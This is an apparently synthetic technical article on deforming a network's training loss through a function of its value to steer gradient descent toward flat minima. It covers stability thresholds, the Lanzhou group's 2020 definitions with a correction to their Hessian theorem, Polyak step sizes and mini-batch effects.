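# Deforming the training loss to steer gradient descent toward flat minima

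## Loss surfaces, gradient descent and flat minima

Loss deformation is a technique for training neural networks that applies a function to the value of the training loss, which measures how badly a network fits its training examples. This changes the steps that the training algorithm takes. People who use it hope to reach a flat minimum, a setting of the network around which the loss rises only slowly, because many researchers think that networks at flat minima do better on new data. The idea builds on older work about how gradient descent moves and where it can stop.

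### The loss and the data

A neural network is a function with a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs one score for each of K possible classes. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The cross-entropy loss for one image is −ln p, where p is the probability assigned to the correct class. A p of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a p of 0.01 gives 4.61. The loss reaches 0 only when p is 1, and it has no upper limit.

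A uniform guess over K classes sets p to 1/K and gives a loss of ln K, which is 2.30 for ten classes, 4.61 for 100 and 6.91 for 1,000. A network with small random weights starts near this value, and CS231n, Stanford's course on deep learning for images, teaches students to check for it. The training loss L is the average cross-entropy over all the training images. Because the images stay fixed during training, L depends only on the weights. The term "original loss" refers to L before any further function is applied to it.

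Much of the evidence on flat minima comes from convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across an image so that the same weights respond to a local pattern wherever it appears. Two common families are VGG, a plain stack of convolutional layers, and ResNet, which adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. Researchers usually compare them on three datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. CIFAR-100 has the same numbers of images in 100 classes, which leaves only 500 training images per class. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images whose highest-scoring class is correct.

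### Gradient descent

The loss surface gives the loss at every setting of a network's weights. With two weights, it would look like ordinary terrain, with each setting a point on the map and the loss its height. Real networks have far more weights, often millions, and Li, Xu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* that a plot can show only a slice of the surface along one or two directions.

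The gradient ∇L is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent steps the other way:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

The vector w holds all the weights, and the learning rate η scales each step. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares gradient descent to finding low ground in the dark by letting a ball roll a little, stopping it, and letting it roll again. For a small η, each step lowers the loss by about η times the squared length of the gradient. Gradient descent stops wherever the gradient is zero, which may be at a local minimum, a point lower than its surroundings but not necessarily the lowest overall.

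Calculating the gradient over a whole dataset at every step takes a lot of compute, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a mini-batch, a small random sample that changes at each step. Batches usually hold 32 to 512 examples (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016, *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*). One pass through the training set is called an epoch. With batches of 128, an epoch of CIFAR-10 takes 391 steps.

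The estimated gradient is noisy, and the noise affects where training ends up. Suppose a few training photographs show huskies in snow. Hanada explains that the full loss might have a local minimum at weights that encode the false rule "snow means dog". That minimum disappears from the loss of any batch without those photographs, so the weights can move away from it.

Practical training adds three refinements to the basic step:

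- **Momentum** replaces the current gradient with a running sum of past ones, the velocity: v ← ρv + ∇L(w), then w ← w − ηv. Li, Krishna and Xu (2020), in *Training Neural Networks, Part 2*, give 0.9 or 0.99 as typical values of ρ. With ρ = 0.9, a gradient that stays constant builds up a velocity ten times its own size.
- **Weight decay** adds a penalty proportional to the squared size of the weights. If the penalty is (λ/2)‖w‖², each plain step also multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ.
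- **A learning-rate schedule** lowers η during training, either in sudden drops or along a smooth curve such as half a cosine wave.

Li and colleagues plotted the loss surfaces of ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. They trained the networks for 300 epochs with Nesterov momentum, batches of 128 and a weight decay of 0.0005. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epochs 150, 225 and 275. At the starting rate, weight decay alone would shrink the weights by about 2% per epoch.

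### Sharpness and the stability threshold

The gradient gives the slope of the surface, and the Hessian gives its curvature. The Hessian H is the table of all second derivatives of L, with one row and one column per weight. Its eigenvectors are directions in the space of weights, and the eigenvalue of each is the curvature of the surface along that direction. Sharpness, unless another measure is named, means the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the original loss. It limits how fast the loss can climb near a minimum w*. For a small displacement d,

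L(w* + d) − L(w*) ≈ ½ dᵀHd ≤ ½ × sharpness × ‖d‖²

Sharpness also determines whether gradient descent can stay at a minimum at all. Take a loss with a single weight x and curvature a, L = a x²/2. Its minimum is at x = 0 and its gradient is ax, so one step of gradient descent gives

x ← x − ηax = (1 − ηa) x

Each step multiplies x by the same factor, and after t steps the weight is (1 − ηa)ᵗ times its starting value. It shrinks to zero only if the factor lies between −1 and 1. Since a and η are both positive, that means ηa < 2, or

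a < 2/η

The stability threshold is 2/η. If a is below 1/η, the weight moves towards the minimum from one side. Between 1/η and 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands on the other side, but closer than before. Above 2/η, each step lands further away, and the oscillation grows without limit.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with two weights whose curvatures are 20 and 1. At a learning rate of 0.09 the threshold is 22.2. Each step multiplies the steep weight's displacement from the minimum by −0.8, and both weights converge. At 0.11 the threshold falls to 18.2 and the factor becomes −1.2, so after ten steps the steep weight is about six times as far from the minimum as it started. The shallow weight still converges. On any quadratic surface the motion splits in this way into independent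 one-weight problems, one per eigenvector, so whether the run converges depends on the largest eigenvalue.

The loss surface of a real network is only roughly quadratic, and only close to a given point, but the calculation still implies that the learning rate limits the minima at which gradient descent can settle. At η = 0.1, plain gradient descent can settle at a minimum of sharpness 15 but not at one of sharpness 30, however low the loss there. Standard (Polyak) momentum raises the threshold to (2 + 2ρ)/η, which is 3.8/η for ρ = 0.9. These formulas assume gradients from the full training set. In that setting, Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness tends to rise during training until it hovers around the threshold, a regime they call the edge of stability.

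### Many minima, different test results

Training lowers the loss on the labelled images in the training set. A classifier is useful only if it also works on new images, an ability called generalisation. Researchers measure this on a test set kept out of training, and the difference between training and test performance is the generalisation gap.

We can infer little about this gap from a low training loss. Li and colleagues note that gradient methods often bring the training loss close to zero even with randomised labels, and a network that has fitted random labels has learned no rule that applies to new images. A large network typically has many more weights than training images, so very different weight settings can fit the images equally well.

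Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, show this on a fixed set of images. They trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 handwritten digits, and compared them on the loss surface of the 1% subset. Every network was at a minimum of that surface, but those trained on more digits scored higher on the test set. They also produced bad minima deliberately by adding mislabelled images to the training data. The resulting networks still fitted the original, correctly labelled images but did poorly on new ones.

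So the training loss alone cannot tell a good minimum from a bad one. The shape of the surface around the minimum might.

### The flat-minimum hypothesis

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, proposed that networks at flat minima generalise better. They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant. They argued from information theory that weights in such a region can be written down with less precision. A weight that can move by 0.1 either way without harm needs about 6.6 fewer bits than one that can move by only 0.001. A flat minimum therefore has a shorter description, and the principle of minimum description length holds that models with shorter descriptions tend to generalise better.

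Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested a training algorithm that adds the approximate number of bits needed to describe the weights to the error. The training data were 200 noisy points in a plane, where even the best possible classifier gets 9.27% wrong. Ten ordinarily trained networks ended between 1.10 and 1.37 percentage points above that limit, while ten networks with the same starting weights and the new algorithm ended at most 0.25 points above it. The result is clear, but the network had only 20 hidden units, and the other experiments, such as predicting a German stock index from 24 training examples, were no larger in scale, so all of them were far smaller than training an image classifier.

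A second argument is geometric. The training and test images are samples of the same kind, so their loss surfaces should have similar shapes that do not quite line up. *ZENITH* (2026), a paper on an optimisation method, models the mismatch as a sideways shift of the surface by a vector Δ. The inequality for sharpness then bounds the extra loss on test data by ½ × sharpness × ‖Δ‖². With a shift of length 0.1, a minimum of sharpness 20 could add up to 0.1 to the test loss, and a minimum of sharpness 200 up to 1.0. The bound assumes that the test surface is a shifted copy of the training surface, which nobody has shown for real networks.

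Experiments on batch size made the hypothesis prominent in deep learning. Very large batches make it easier to spread training over many processors, but practitioners had noticed that they gave worse test accuracy. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with batches of 256 and again with batches of a tenth of the training set, five times each. They measured sharpness by searching a small box around the final weights for the highest loss, then expressing its rise above the loss at the final weights as a percentage of one plus that loss. This measure is related to the largest Hessian eigenvalue but not equal to it. The averages for their four convolutional networks were as follows.

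| Network and data | Training accuracy, small / large batch | Test accuracy, small / large batch | Sharpness measure, small / large batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, CIFAR-10 | 99.89% / 99.66% | 80.04% / 77.26% | 28.58 / 707.23 |
| Deep, CIFAR-10 | 99.99% / 99.99% | 89.24% / 87.26% | 8.68 / 925.32 |
| Shallow, CIFAR-100 | 99.56% / 99.88% | 49.58% / 46.45% | 29.85 / 258.75 |
| Deep, CIFAR-100 | 99.10% / 99.57% | 63.08% / 57.81% | 12.83 / 421.84 |

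Training accuracy was almost the same in every pair, but the large-batch runs scored 2 to 5 points lower on the test set and ended at much sharper minima. Keskar and colleagues attributed this to noise in the gradients. Each minimum lies in a basin, the region from which descent leads to it. The noisy gradients of small batches can push the weights out of a narrow basin, which is called escape. Training then continues until the weights reach a basin too wide for the noise to push them out. Large batches give less noisy gradients, so the weights stay in the first basin they enter.

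In a further experiment that fits this account, the researchers began with small batches and switched to large ones after a varying number of epochs. Switching early brought no benefit, but after enough small-batch epochs, the large-batch phase ended with good test accuracy and low sharpness, as if small-batch training had already reached a wide basin.

None of this proves that sharpness caused the lower accuracy. Larger batches also mean fewer weight updates per epoch, and Hoffer and colleagues later closed the accuracy gap by adjusting the number of updates, according to *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021). Researchers also dispute the hypothesis itself, partly because Dinh and colleagues showed that rescaling a network's weights can change its sharpness at will without changing its outputs.

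Keskar and colleagues also tested whether changing the geometry of the loss function would help large batches. They used data augmentation, which adds flipped, rotated and shifted copies of the training images. For the deep network on CIFAR-100, large batches then reached 65.88% test accuracy, compared with 63.05% for small batches with the same augmentation. Despite the good test result, the large-batch minimum was still sharp, with a sharpness measure of 271. Augmentation reshapes the surface by changing the images over which the loss is averaged, whereas loss deformation changes the height of the surface directly.

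## What counts as deforming a loss surface, and the formal conditions

Once a function g acts on the loss value, the training program follows the gradient of g(L) instead of the gradient of L. By the chain rule,

∇g(L) = s(L) ∇L

where the slope factor s(L) is the derivative of g at the current loss. Where s(L) is positive, the deformed gradient points the same way as the original one and differs only in length.

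### Where the idea comes from

The term "deforming the loss surface" comes from a group based mainly at Lanzhou University in China. In *Deforming the Loss Surface*, a July 2020 preprint, Chen, Jin and colleagues observed that researchers usually take the shape of the loss surface as fixed, and proposed changing it during training so that the optimiser ends up at a different minimum. The group's September 2020 paper, *Deforming the Loss Surface to Affect the Behaviour of the Optimizer*, loosened the conditions and changed the vocabulary, so that a "deformation function" became a "vertical deformation mapping". In 2024, Chen, Jin and Shang published a journal paper on reshaping the loss landscape. *Vertical Deformation Mapping* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the September 2020 vocabulary and added an argument from diffusion theory about how quickly noise drives the weights out of a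 sharp minimum.

In July 2020 the group believed that nobody had proposed deforming a loss surface before. That may be right for neural networks, but physicists had done something very similar to energy surfaces two decades earlier. *A Stochastic Tunneling Approach for Global Minimization of Complex Potential Energy Landscapes*, from 1999, aims to fix a problem with simulated annealing, which searches an energy surface by taking random steps. The usual form accepts every step down, and accepts a step up of size ΔE with probability e^(−ΔE/T), where the temperature T falls over time. The search gets stuck when the barriers between neighbouring minima are much higher than the difference in energy between those minima, because by the time T is low enough for the search to favour the lower minimum, it is too low for the search to cross the barriers.

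Stochastic tunnelling replaces the energy E with a nonlinear function f(E) that compresses the high barriers. For a small step, the change in f is about f′(E)ΔE, so the search behaves as it would on the original surface at a temperature of T/f′(E), which depends on the energy. Loss deformation similarly turns the fixed learning rate η of gradient descent into one that depends on the loss, η s(L). *Protein Folding Simulations in a Deformed Energy Landscape* (2000) applied a modified version of stochastic tunnelling to a small peptide, with f chosen so that all the minima kept their relative location.

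### The definitions of 2020

The September preprint begins with a general notion, the deformation mapping. It takes a loss and a set of weights and returns a new loss and a new set of weights, under two conditions:

1. The deformed loss is differentiable.
2. The mapping keeps the order of the weights along each axis. If a given weight is smaller at one point than at another, its new value is smaller there too.

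A vertical deformation mapping has to meet two more:

3. The weights stay as they are.
4. The slope factor exists and is not negative for every loss of zero or more.

Chen and colleagues had set stricter conditions in July. The mapping had to change at least one loss value, which rules out the identity g(L) = L. It also had to preserve the strict order of the losses along each axis, and the slope factor had to be positive.

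Taken literally, condition 1 fails for most image classifiers even before the loss is deformed. Their layers usually contain the ReLU function, max(0, x), whose kink at zero creates kinks in the loss. Training still works because the weights almost never land exactly on a kink, and the software assigns a slope there if they do. A kink in g at a single loss value is no worse, unless training drives the loss toward that value.

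### Trying the conditions on particular functions

| g(L) | Slope factor | July conditions | September conditions | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L − 0.9 | 1 | Pass | Pass | None |
| A constant | 0 | Fail | Pass | No learning |
| (L − 1)³ | 3(L − 1)² | Fail at L = 1 | Pass | Stalls near a loss of 1 |
| ½L² | L | Fail at L = 0 | Pass | Slows as the loss falls |
| √L | 1/(2√L) | Fail at L = 0 | Fail at L = 0 | Ever longer steps, relative to the gradient of L, as the loss falls |
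| ln(eᴸ − 1.9) | eᴸ/(eᴸ − 1.9) | Fail for L ≤ 0.64 | Fail for L ≤ 0.64 | Works while the loss stays above 0.64 |

The constant function is the clearest example of why condition 4 is too weak. Its slope factor is zero everywhere, which counts as "not negative", so it qualifies as a vertical deformation mapping. But a network trained on it learns nothing, and weight decay, if used, still shrinks the weights.

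A function that is flat over only part of its range causes a subtler problem. Let g be 0 for losses up to 0.1 and (L − 0.1)² above that. This g satisfies the September conditions, but it gives a network with a loss of 0.02 and one with a loss of 0.08 the same deformed loss of zero. The second network might have been halfway down a slope on the original surface, but on the deformed surface it is at a minimum.

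A strictly increasing g cannot do this. Suppose w* is a local minimum of L, so that L(w*) ≤ L(w) for every nearby w. Applying g to both sides gives g(L(w*)) ≤ g(L(w)), so w* is also a local minimum of the deformed loss. Conversely, if there are points arbitrarily close to w* where L is lower than L(w*), then g(L) is also lower there, so w* is not a local minimum of the deformed loss. The two surfaces therefore have the same minima, in the same order from lowest to highest.

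That is still not enough for training. The function (L − 1)³ is strictly increasing, yet its slope factor is zero at a loss of 1, so every point at that height has a zero gradient, even where L is steep. A ten-class network starts near a loss of 2.30, where the factor is 5.1. The factor falls to 0.03 at a loss of 1.1 and to 0.0003 at 1.01. With gradients from the full training set, descent slows as the loss nears 1 and never gets below it, unless one large step jumps across. July's requirement of a positive slope factor excludes this case as well as the constant.

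Even the July conditions allow a function that has no effect on training. Subtracting 0.9 from the loss changes the surface and preserves the order of loss values, but the slope factor is 1, so every gradient step stays the same. For one of its simulations on a toy surface with two weights, the July preprint gives the function as ln(exp(ℓ − 0.9)), where ℓ is the loss, which simplifies to ℓ − 0.9. Since the simulation is supposed to show the optimiser taking a different path, the formula is almost certainly a misprint for ln(exp(ℓ) − 0.9). Multiplying the loss by a constant only rescales the learning rate in plain gradient descent. To have any other effect, g needs a slope factor that varies with the loss.

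The square root fails at the other end, where the loss is zero. Take the single-weight loss L = ax²/2 with a = 2, so that L = x² and √L = |x|. The square root turns a smooth bowl into a V, so the gradient no longer shrinks as the weight approaches the minimum. At a learning rate of 0.1, a weight at 0.05 jumps to −0.05 and back indefinitely. If the lowest reachable loss is above zero, there is no kink and this does not happen. Cross-entropy never reaches zero in theory, but single-precision arithmetic rounds an image's loss to exactly zero once the correct class's score leads by about 17. If this happens to a whole batch, computing the gradient of √L requires dividing by zero.

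Adding a small constant ε under the root removes the danger. *AYLA* (2025) includes such a constant in its own transformation of the loss, (Cl + ε)ⁿ, where l is the original loss and C is a scaling constant. The exponent n depends on l, and is below 1 when l < 1/C and above 1 when l > 1/C. The first design goal is to preserve every critical point, meaning every point where the gradient is zero, along with the type of its curvature, so that minima stay minima. This requires a positive slope factor, which the formula does not guarantee. Let u = Cl, ignore ε, and suppose n rises steadily with u. The slope factor is then positive only if n > −u ln u × n′(u). Since −u ln u never exceeds 0.37, this condition holds as long as n′(u) stays below about 2.7 times n. An exponent that switches too abruptly between its two regimes would create new critical points.

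The last row of the table is a setting from the LE family of functions, which the group used on ImageNet in the September preprint. It is undefined for any loss up to 0.64, so it breaks their own condition 4. It can still work because a small network may never reach an average loss that low on the augmented ImageNet training images. A loss of 0.64 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.53 for the correct class. The slope factor, which multiplies the gradient, rises from 1.002 at the starting loss of 6.91 to 17.7 at a loss of 0.7, so a run that approached 0.64 would have much larger gradients before the function became undefined.

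The slope factor must exist and be strictly positive at every loss the run reaches, but not necessarily at every loss down to zero. A negative factor turns minima into maxima and moves the weights uphill on the original loss, which can be useful in small amounts. Flooding does this deliberately by reversing the gradient once the training loss falls below a chosen floor.

### Moving the weights instead of the heights

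Conditions 1 and 2 also allow the opposite kind of mapping, which keeps the height of the surface and moves the weights. Chen and colleagues give the example of reparameterisation, in which a one-to-one map replaces the weights with new ones and so stretches or squeezes the surface along its axes. If we return to L = ax²/2 and train v = x/c instead of x, the loss becomes ac²v²/2. Its curvature is c² times as large, and one step on v changes x by c² times as much. With a = 2 and c = 4, the curvature rises from 2 to 32. At a learning rate of 0.1 the stability threshold is 20, so gradient descent can settle at the minimum when it trains x but not when it trains v, although both versions describe the same network with the same outputs. The result of Dinh and colleagues on rescaled networks, which *A Function Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) summarises, relies on this freedom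 to change the curvature without changing the outputs.

A one-to-one map does not necessarily satisfy the definition. For example, swapping two weights is one-to-one but breaks condition 2. For a continuous mapping, the condition requires each new weight to depend only on its own old value, because otherwise a tiny increase in the old value could come with a drop in the new one.

### Schedules, per-image losses and penalties

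A vertical deformation rescales the step, as a learning-rate schedule does, but its slope factor depends on the loss rather than the epoch. With g(L) = √L, a batch with a loss of 0.04 gets a factor of 2.5 and a batch with a loss of 0.16 gets 1.25, in the same epoch and at the same learning rate. One could record the factors from a single run of plain gradient descent and replay them as a schedule, but that schedule would not fit a run with another starting point. The two methods can also be used together, as in the comparisons of Chen and colleagues, where the networks with a deformed loss still followed a schedule that cut the learning rate tenfold at set epochs.

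Some step-size rules use the loss but are not equivalent to deforming it. The classic Polyak step size is the current loss divided by the squared length of the gradient. Two points with the same loss but gradients of different lengths therefore get different step sizes, which no function of the loss alone can reproduce. *A new algorithmic approach for finding flat minima* (2026) builds on this rule without changing the loss surface. It proves that, for losses that are roughly quadratic near their minima, its version drives the loss to zero while the weights drift towards flatter minima.

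A more consequential confusion concerns where g goes. The training loss is an average over images, and g can act on the average or on each image's loss before averaging. Focal loss does the second. It multiplies the cross-entropy of each image by (1 − p)^γ, with γ often set to 2, so that an image with p = 0.9 counts for a hundredth of its usual loss. The gradients of the two versions, for n images with losses ℓᵢ, are

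g of the average: s(L) × (1/n) Σ ∇ℓᵢ

average of g: (1/n) Σ s(ℓᵢ) ∇ℓᵢ

Applying g to the average loss L is a vertical deformation of L, but applying g to each image's loss before averaging is not. The first multiplies every image's gradient by the same factor, so the step keeps its direction. The second gives each image its own factor, so the direction changes, and the ranking of networks can change too. Suppose network A has losses of 1 and 1 on two images, and network B has losses of 0.1 and 1.7. The averages are 1 and 0.9, so B is better. Squaring the averages gives 1 and 0.81, so B is still better. Averaging the squares gives 1 and 1.45, so A is better, even though squaring is strictly increasing for positive losses.

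Mini-batches blur this line. The program applies g to the loss of the current batch, so over many steps SGD follows the average of g over batches, which is the per-image case with groups in place of single images. For batches of B images the average is approximately

g(L) + ½ g″(L) σ²/B

where σ² is the variance of the loss between images. Suppose g is the square root, the average loss is 0.1, σ is 0.5 and B is 128. The extra term is then −0.0077 against a g(L) of 0.316, or about 2%. With a batch of one the approximation breaks down and the method is simply a per-image loss. So the proof that a strictly increasing g keeps every minimum applies exactly to full-batch training, and only approximately to the batches of 64 to 256 images that Chen and colleagues used.

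Adding a penalty R(w) is a different operation because R depends on the weights, so two settings with the same loss can end up at different heights, and minima move. For the loss ½(x − 1)² with a weight-decay penalty of 0.05x², the minimum shifts from x = 1 to x = 0.909. A vertical deformation alone would leave the minimum at x = 1, but it changes the minimum when combined with the penalty. If the slope factor is 2, the loss gradient doubles while the penalty gradient stays the same, and the minimum moves to x = 0.952. Every network in the July experiments trained with weight decay, so even a strictly increasing g slightly changed the minima available to the optimiser, much as a weaker weight decay would have done.

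## What a deformed loss does to each training step

With gradients from the full training set and no momentum, one step of gradient descent on the deformed loss is

w ← w − η s(L) ∇L(w)

Gradient descent on a deformed loss g(L) is ordinary gradient descent on the original loss L with a learning rate of η s(L), where the slope factor s(L) = g′(L) changes with the loss. For g(L) = ln L, the slope factor is 1/L, so at η = 0.1 the effective learning rate is 0.05 when the loss is 2 and 1 when the loss is 0.1.

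### Learning rates tied to the loss

An appendix to *A Study of Condition Numbers for First-Order Optimization* (2020) derives this identity for any increasing g and applies it to logistic regression, a classifier with two classes and a single layer of weights. In *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) analyse a learning rate close to η/L. They show that for the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy with two classes, this rule is the same as gradient descent with a fixed learning rate on a transformed loss. The transformed loss is ln(eᴸ − 1), which Chen and colleagues had tried on an image classifier in July 2020.

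Zhang and colleagues assume that a straight boundary separates the two classes with a margin γ. The sharpness of the loss surface is then never larger than the loss itself, so the surface flattens as the loss falls, and gradient descent with a fixed learning rate slows down. Dividing each step by the loss makes up for the flattening. The table gives the number of steps each method needs for a margin of 0.1 and a target loss of one in a million, according to their comparison of proven bounds, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

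| Learning rate | Steps needed for loss ε | With γ = 0.1, ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Small, fixed | 1/(γ²ε) | 100,000,000 |
| Large, fixed | 1/(γ²√ε) | 100,000 |
| Small, divided by the loss | ln(1/ε)/γ² | 1,400 |
| Large, divided by the loss | 1/γ² | 100 |

The last row needs a very large η, about 5,500 in this example, and the loss may rise at some steps. Zhang and colleagues also prove that this speed requires large steps. On one small dataset, any run whose loss never rises needs a number of steps that grows with ln(1/ε).

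These results concern training speed. The loss of logistic regression on separable data has no sharp or flat minima to choose between, because it keeps falling as the weights grow. Fast training also does not guarantee low error on new data. *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (2025) combines these speed bounds with a bound on that error, but the resulting guarantee seems to depend on the margin less favourably than it could.

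### The path under infinitely small steps

If η shrinks towards zero while the number of steps grows to match, gradient descent becomes gradient flow, a continuous motion that obeys dw/dt = −∇L. On the deformed loss, the motion obeys dw/dt = −s(L)∇L. As long as s(L) stays positive, the two velocities have the same direction at every point, so both motions follow the same curve to the same minimum and differ only in timing.

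Suppose two weights have curvatures 1 and 20, so that L = ½x² + 10y², and start at x = 1, y = 1. Gradient flow gives x = e^(−t) and y = e^(−20t), so y = x²⁰ throughout. By the time x has halved, y has shrunk to about a millionth. Gradient flow on any deformed loss with a positive slope factor follows this same curve to the minimum.

Cohen and colleagues found that, for many of their networks, gradient descent at different learning rates η follows the gradient-flow path until the sharpness reaches 2/η, and leaves it shortly afterwards. For a VGG network on CIFAR-10, the sharpness along that path rose from about 6 to 2,228. Staying on the path throughout training would require a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, while a learning rate of 0.16 trained the network in 329 steps. Practical learning rates are therefore far too large for gradient descent to follow gradient flow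 throughout training, and a deformation with a large slope factor makes the weights leave the path even earlier.

Any difference in the minimum reached must therefore come from finite steps, momentum, gradient noise, or a term such as weight decay that sits outside g, all of which are absent from gradient flow on L. Arora, Li and Panigrahi (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning*, prove that descent on √L drifts towards flatter minima, and they note that this drift does not exist under gradient flow because it needs a finite learning rate.

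### The curvature of the deformed surface

Whether finite steps can settle at a minimum depends on curvature. Differentiating s(L)∇L once more, with the product rule, gives the Hessian of the deformed loss:

Hessian of g(L) = s(L) H + g″(L) ∇L ∇Lᵀ

The entry in row i and column j of the outer product ∇L ∇Lᵀ is the ith slope times the jth slope. The second term appears because the slope factor changes as the weights move. *Loss-Transformation Invariance in the Damped Newton Method* (Shestakov, Bohara and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula.

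Theorem 1 of *Deforming the Loss Surface to Affect the Behaviour of the Optimizer* omits this second term. It gives the eigenvalues of the deformed Hessian as s(L) times the original ones, and its proof equates the second derivative of g(L) with s(L) times the second derivative of L. The July preprint has the same theorem and proof. The theorem is correct only where the gradient is zero or where g″(L) is zero, as it is everywhere for a linear g.

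The theorem's error can be large. For L = x² and g(L) = ½L², a function the group used in training, the deformed loss is ½x⁴ and its curvature is 6x². The theorem gives 2x², a third of the true value. For the same L and g(L) = ln L, the theorem gives a curvature of 2/x², but the true curvature is −2/x², so even the sign is wrong.

In any direction at right angles to the gradient, the outer product has no effect, and the curvature is exactly s(L) times the original. Most of the functions the group recommends have a slope factor that falls as the loss rises, over at least part of their range. There g″ is negative, so the deformed surface is less curved along the gradient than Theorem 1 implies. The largest eigenvalue of its Hessian lies between s(L) times the second-largest eigenvalue of H and s(L) times the largest.

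The missing term matters in practice for Newton's method, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian. Shestakov and colleagues prove that Newton steps on L and g(L) lie along the same line but generally differ in length. If Theorem 1 were right everywhere, s(L) would cancel and the two steps would be identical. In one of their examples, the loss is ln(1 + x²) and the starting point is x = 0.8. The classical method diverges, with its first step landing at −2.84. On the transformed loss 2x arctan(x), the first step lands at −0.76 and the method converges. A step of 0.43 times the usual length on the original loss would have reached the same point.

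### The changed stability threshold

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the outer product disappears and the curvature of the deformed surface really is s times the original curvature. Plain gradient descent can settle there only if s times the sharpness is below 2/η. In terms of the original loss, the threshold becomes

sharpness < 2/(η s)

where s is the slope factor at the loss of that minimum. At η = 0.1 the threshold is 20 if s = 1, and 2 if s = 10. For a single weight near a minimum of curvature a, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηsa:

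| Curvature a | Multiplier, s = 1 | Multiplier, s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −4 |
| 15 | −0.5 | −14 |

Without deformation, gradient descent can settle at any of the three minima. With a slope factor of 10, each step takes a weight near the minimum of curvature 5 past that minimum, to four times its previous distance from it. A weight near the minimum of curvature 1 now reaches that minimum in a single step and stays there.

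Weights may stay near a minimum even after it becomes unstable, because the slope factor changes as the loss climbs and the overshooting can stop growing. For example, g(L) = ln(eᴸ − 0.9), one of the group's functions, has a slope factor of 10 at a loss of zero, which falls towards 1 at high losses. If the minimum has curvature 5 and a loss of zero, and the weight starts 0.01 away from it, the next positions are −0.040, 0.153, −0.353 and 0.165. The weight then keeps alternating between about −0.353 and 0.165, and the original loss alternates between 0.31 and 0.07. The weight escapes only if one of these swings crosses the rim of the basin, or if the swings push other weights towards a flatter region.

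The threshold also depends on the loss at the minimum. With g(L) = ln L and η = 0.1, a minimum with a loss of 0.5 has a slope factor of 2 and a threshold of 10, while one with a loss of 0.1 has a slope factor of 10 and a threshold of 2. If both have a curvature of 5, gradient descent can stay at the first but not at the second, even though the second fits the training images better. A deformation that is steeper at low losses therefore selects against low training loss as well as against sharpness.

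Lowering the learning rate during training works against the deformation. The group's ResNet-20, a 20-layer ResNet, trained at a learning rate of 0.1, then 0.01 and finally 0.001. For a slope factor of 10, plain gradient descent would have curvature thresholds of 2, 20 and 200 in the three phases, so it could again settle in a minimum of curvature 5 after the first drop. When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.0067 in a run with full-batch gradients, the sharpness started to rise at once and stopped only at the new, higher threshold. Some of the flatness that a deformation gains early in training could be lost in the same way, unless the slope factor rises enough to offset the drop in learning rate.

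### The Polyak step size as descent on a squared loss

When the lowest possible loss L* is not zero, the Polyak step size becomes (L − L*)/‖∇L‖², which no deformation with a fixed learning rate can reproduce. In *New Perspectives on the Polyak Stepsize*, Orabona and D'Orazio (2025) split this step size into two parts. L − L* is the slope factor of the transformed loss ½(L − L*)², and 1/‖∇L‖² is the learning rate for descent on that loss. For convex losses, they prove that this learning rate always matches a measure of the transformed loss's curvature at the current point, which explains why the method adapts to so many different surfaces.

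If L* is zero, the transformed loss is ½L², the same function as in the group's experiments, but the Polyak rule behaves very differently from gradient descent with a fixed learning rate. On L = ax²/2 the Polyak rule gives a step size of 1/(2a), so every step halves the distance to the minimum, whatever the curvature. With a fixed learning rate on ½L², the steps shrink towards zero as the loss falls. Neither method can drive the weights out of a sharp minimum with zero loss, because the Polyak rule reduces its step size as the curvature rises, and the fixed-rate version has a slope factor of zero there, which makes its threshold infinite.

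Orabona and D'Orazio also prove that some variants of the rule stop short of the minimum when the lowest loss is unknown or when the gradients come from random samples. This leftover error comes from the method itself and is not just a weakness of earlier proofs.

### Mini-batches

Because g acts on the loss L_B of the current mini-batch, the step is −η s(L_B)∇L_B, and the slope factor s(L_B) differs from batch to batch. Suppose the average loss is 0.1, the loss varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.5, and batches hold 128 images. Batch losses then typically range from 0.056 to 0.144. With g(L) = ln L, the slope factor is 17.9 at the lower loss and 6.9 at the higher one, so a batch the network fits well gets 2.6 times as much weight as one it fits badly. Well-fitted batches usually have smaller gradients, which offsets part of the difference.

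This weighting moves the point where the average step is zero. Suppose one batch has the loss ½(x + 1)² and another has ½(x − 1)² + 1. Their average, ½x² + 1, has its minimum at x = 0, where the two gradients, 1 and −1, cancel. With g(L) = ln L, the slope factors at x = 0 are 2 and 0.67. The average gradient there becomes 0.67, so descent moves x towards −1, the minimum of the batch with the lower loss.

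In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) trained networks with mini-batch SGD on subsets of CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, and found that "batch sharpness" settles at the stability threshold, 2/η. Batch sharpness is the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient. The sharpness of the full training loss settled below 2/η, and smaller batches made it settle lower still. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes a mechanism for this gap.

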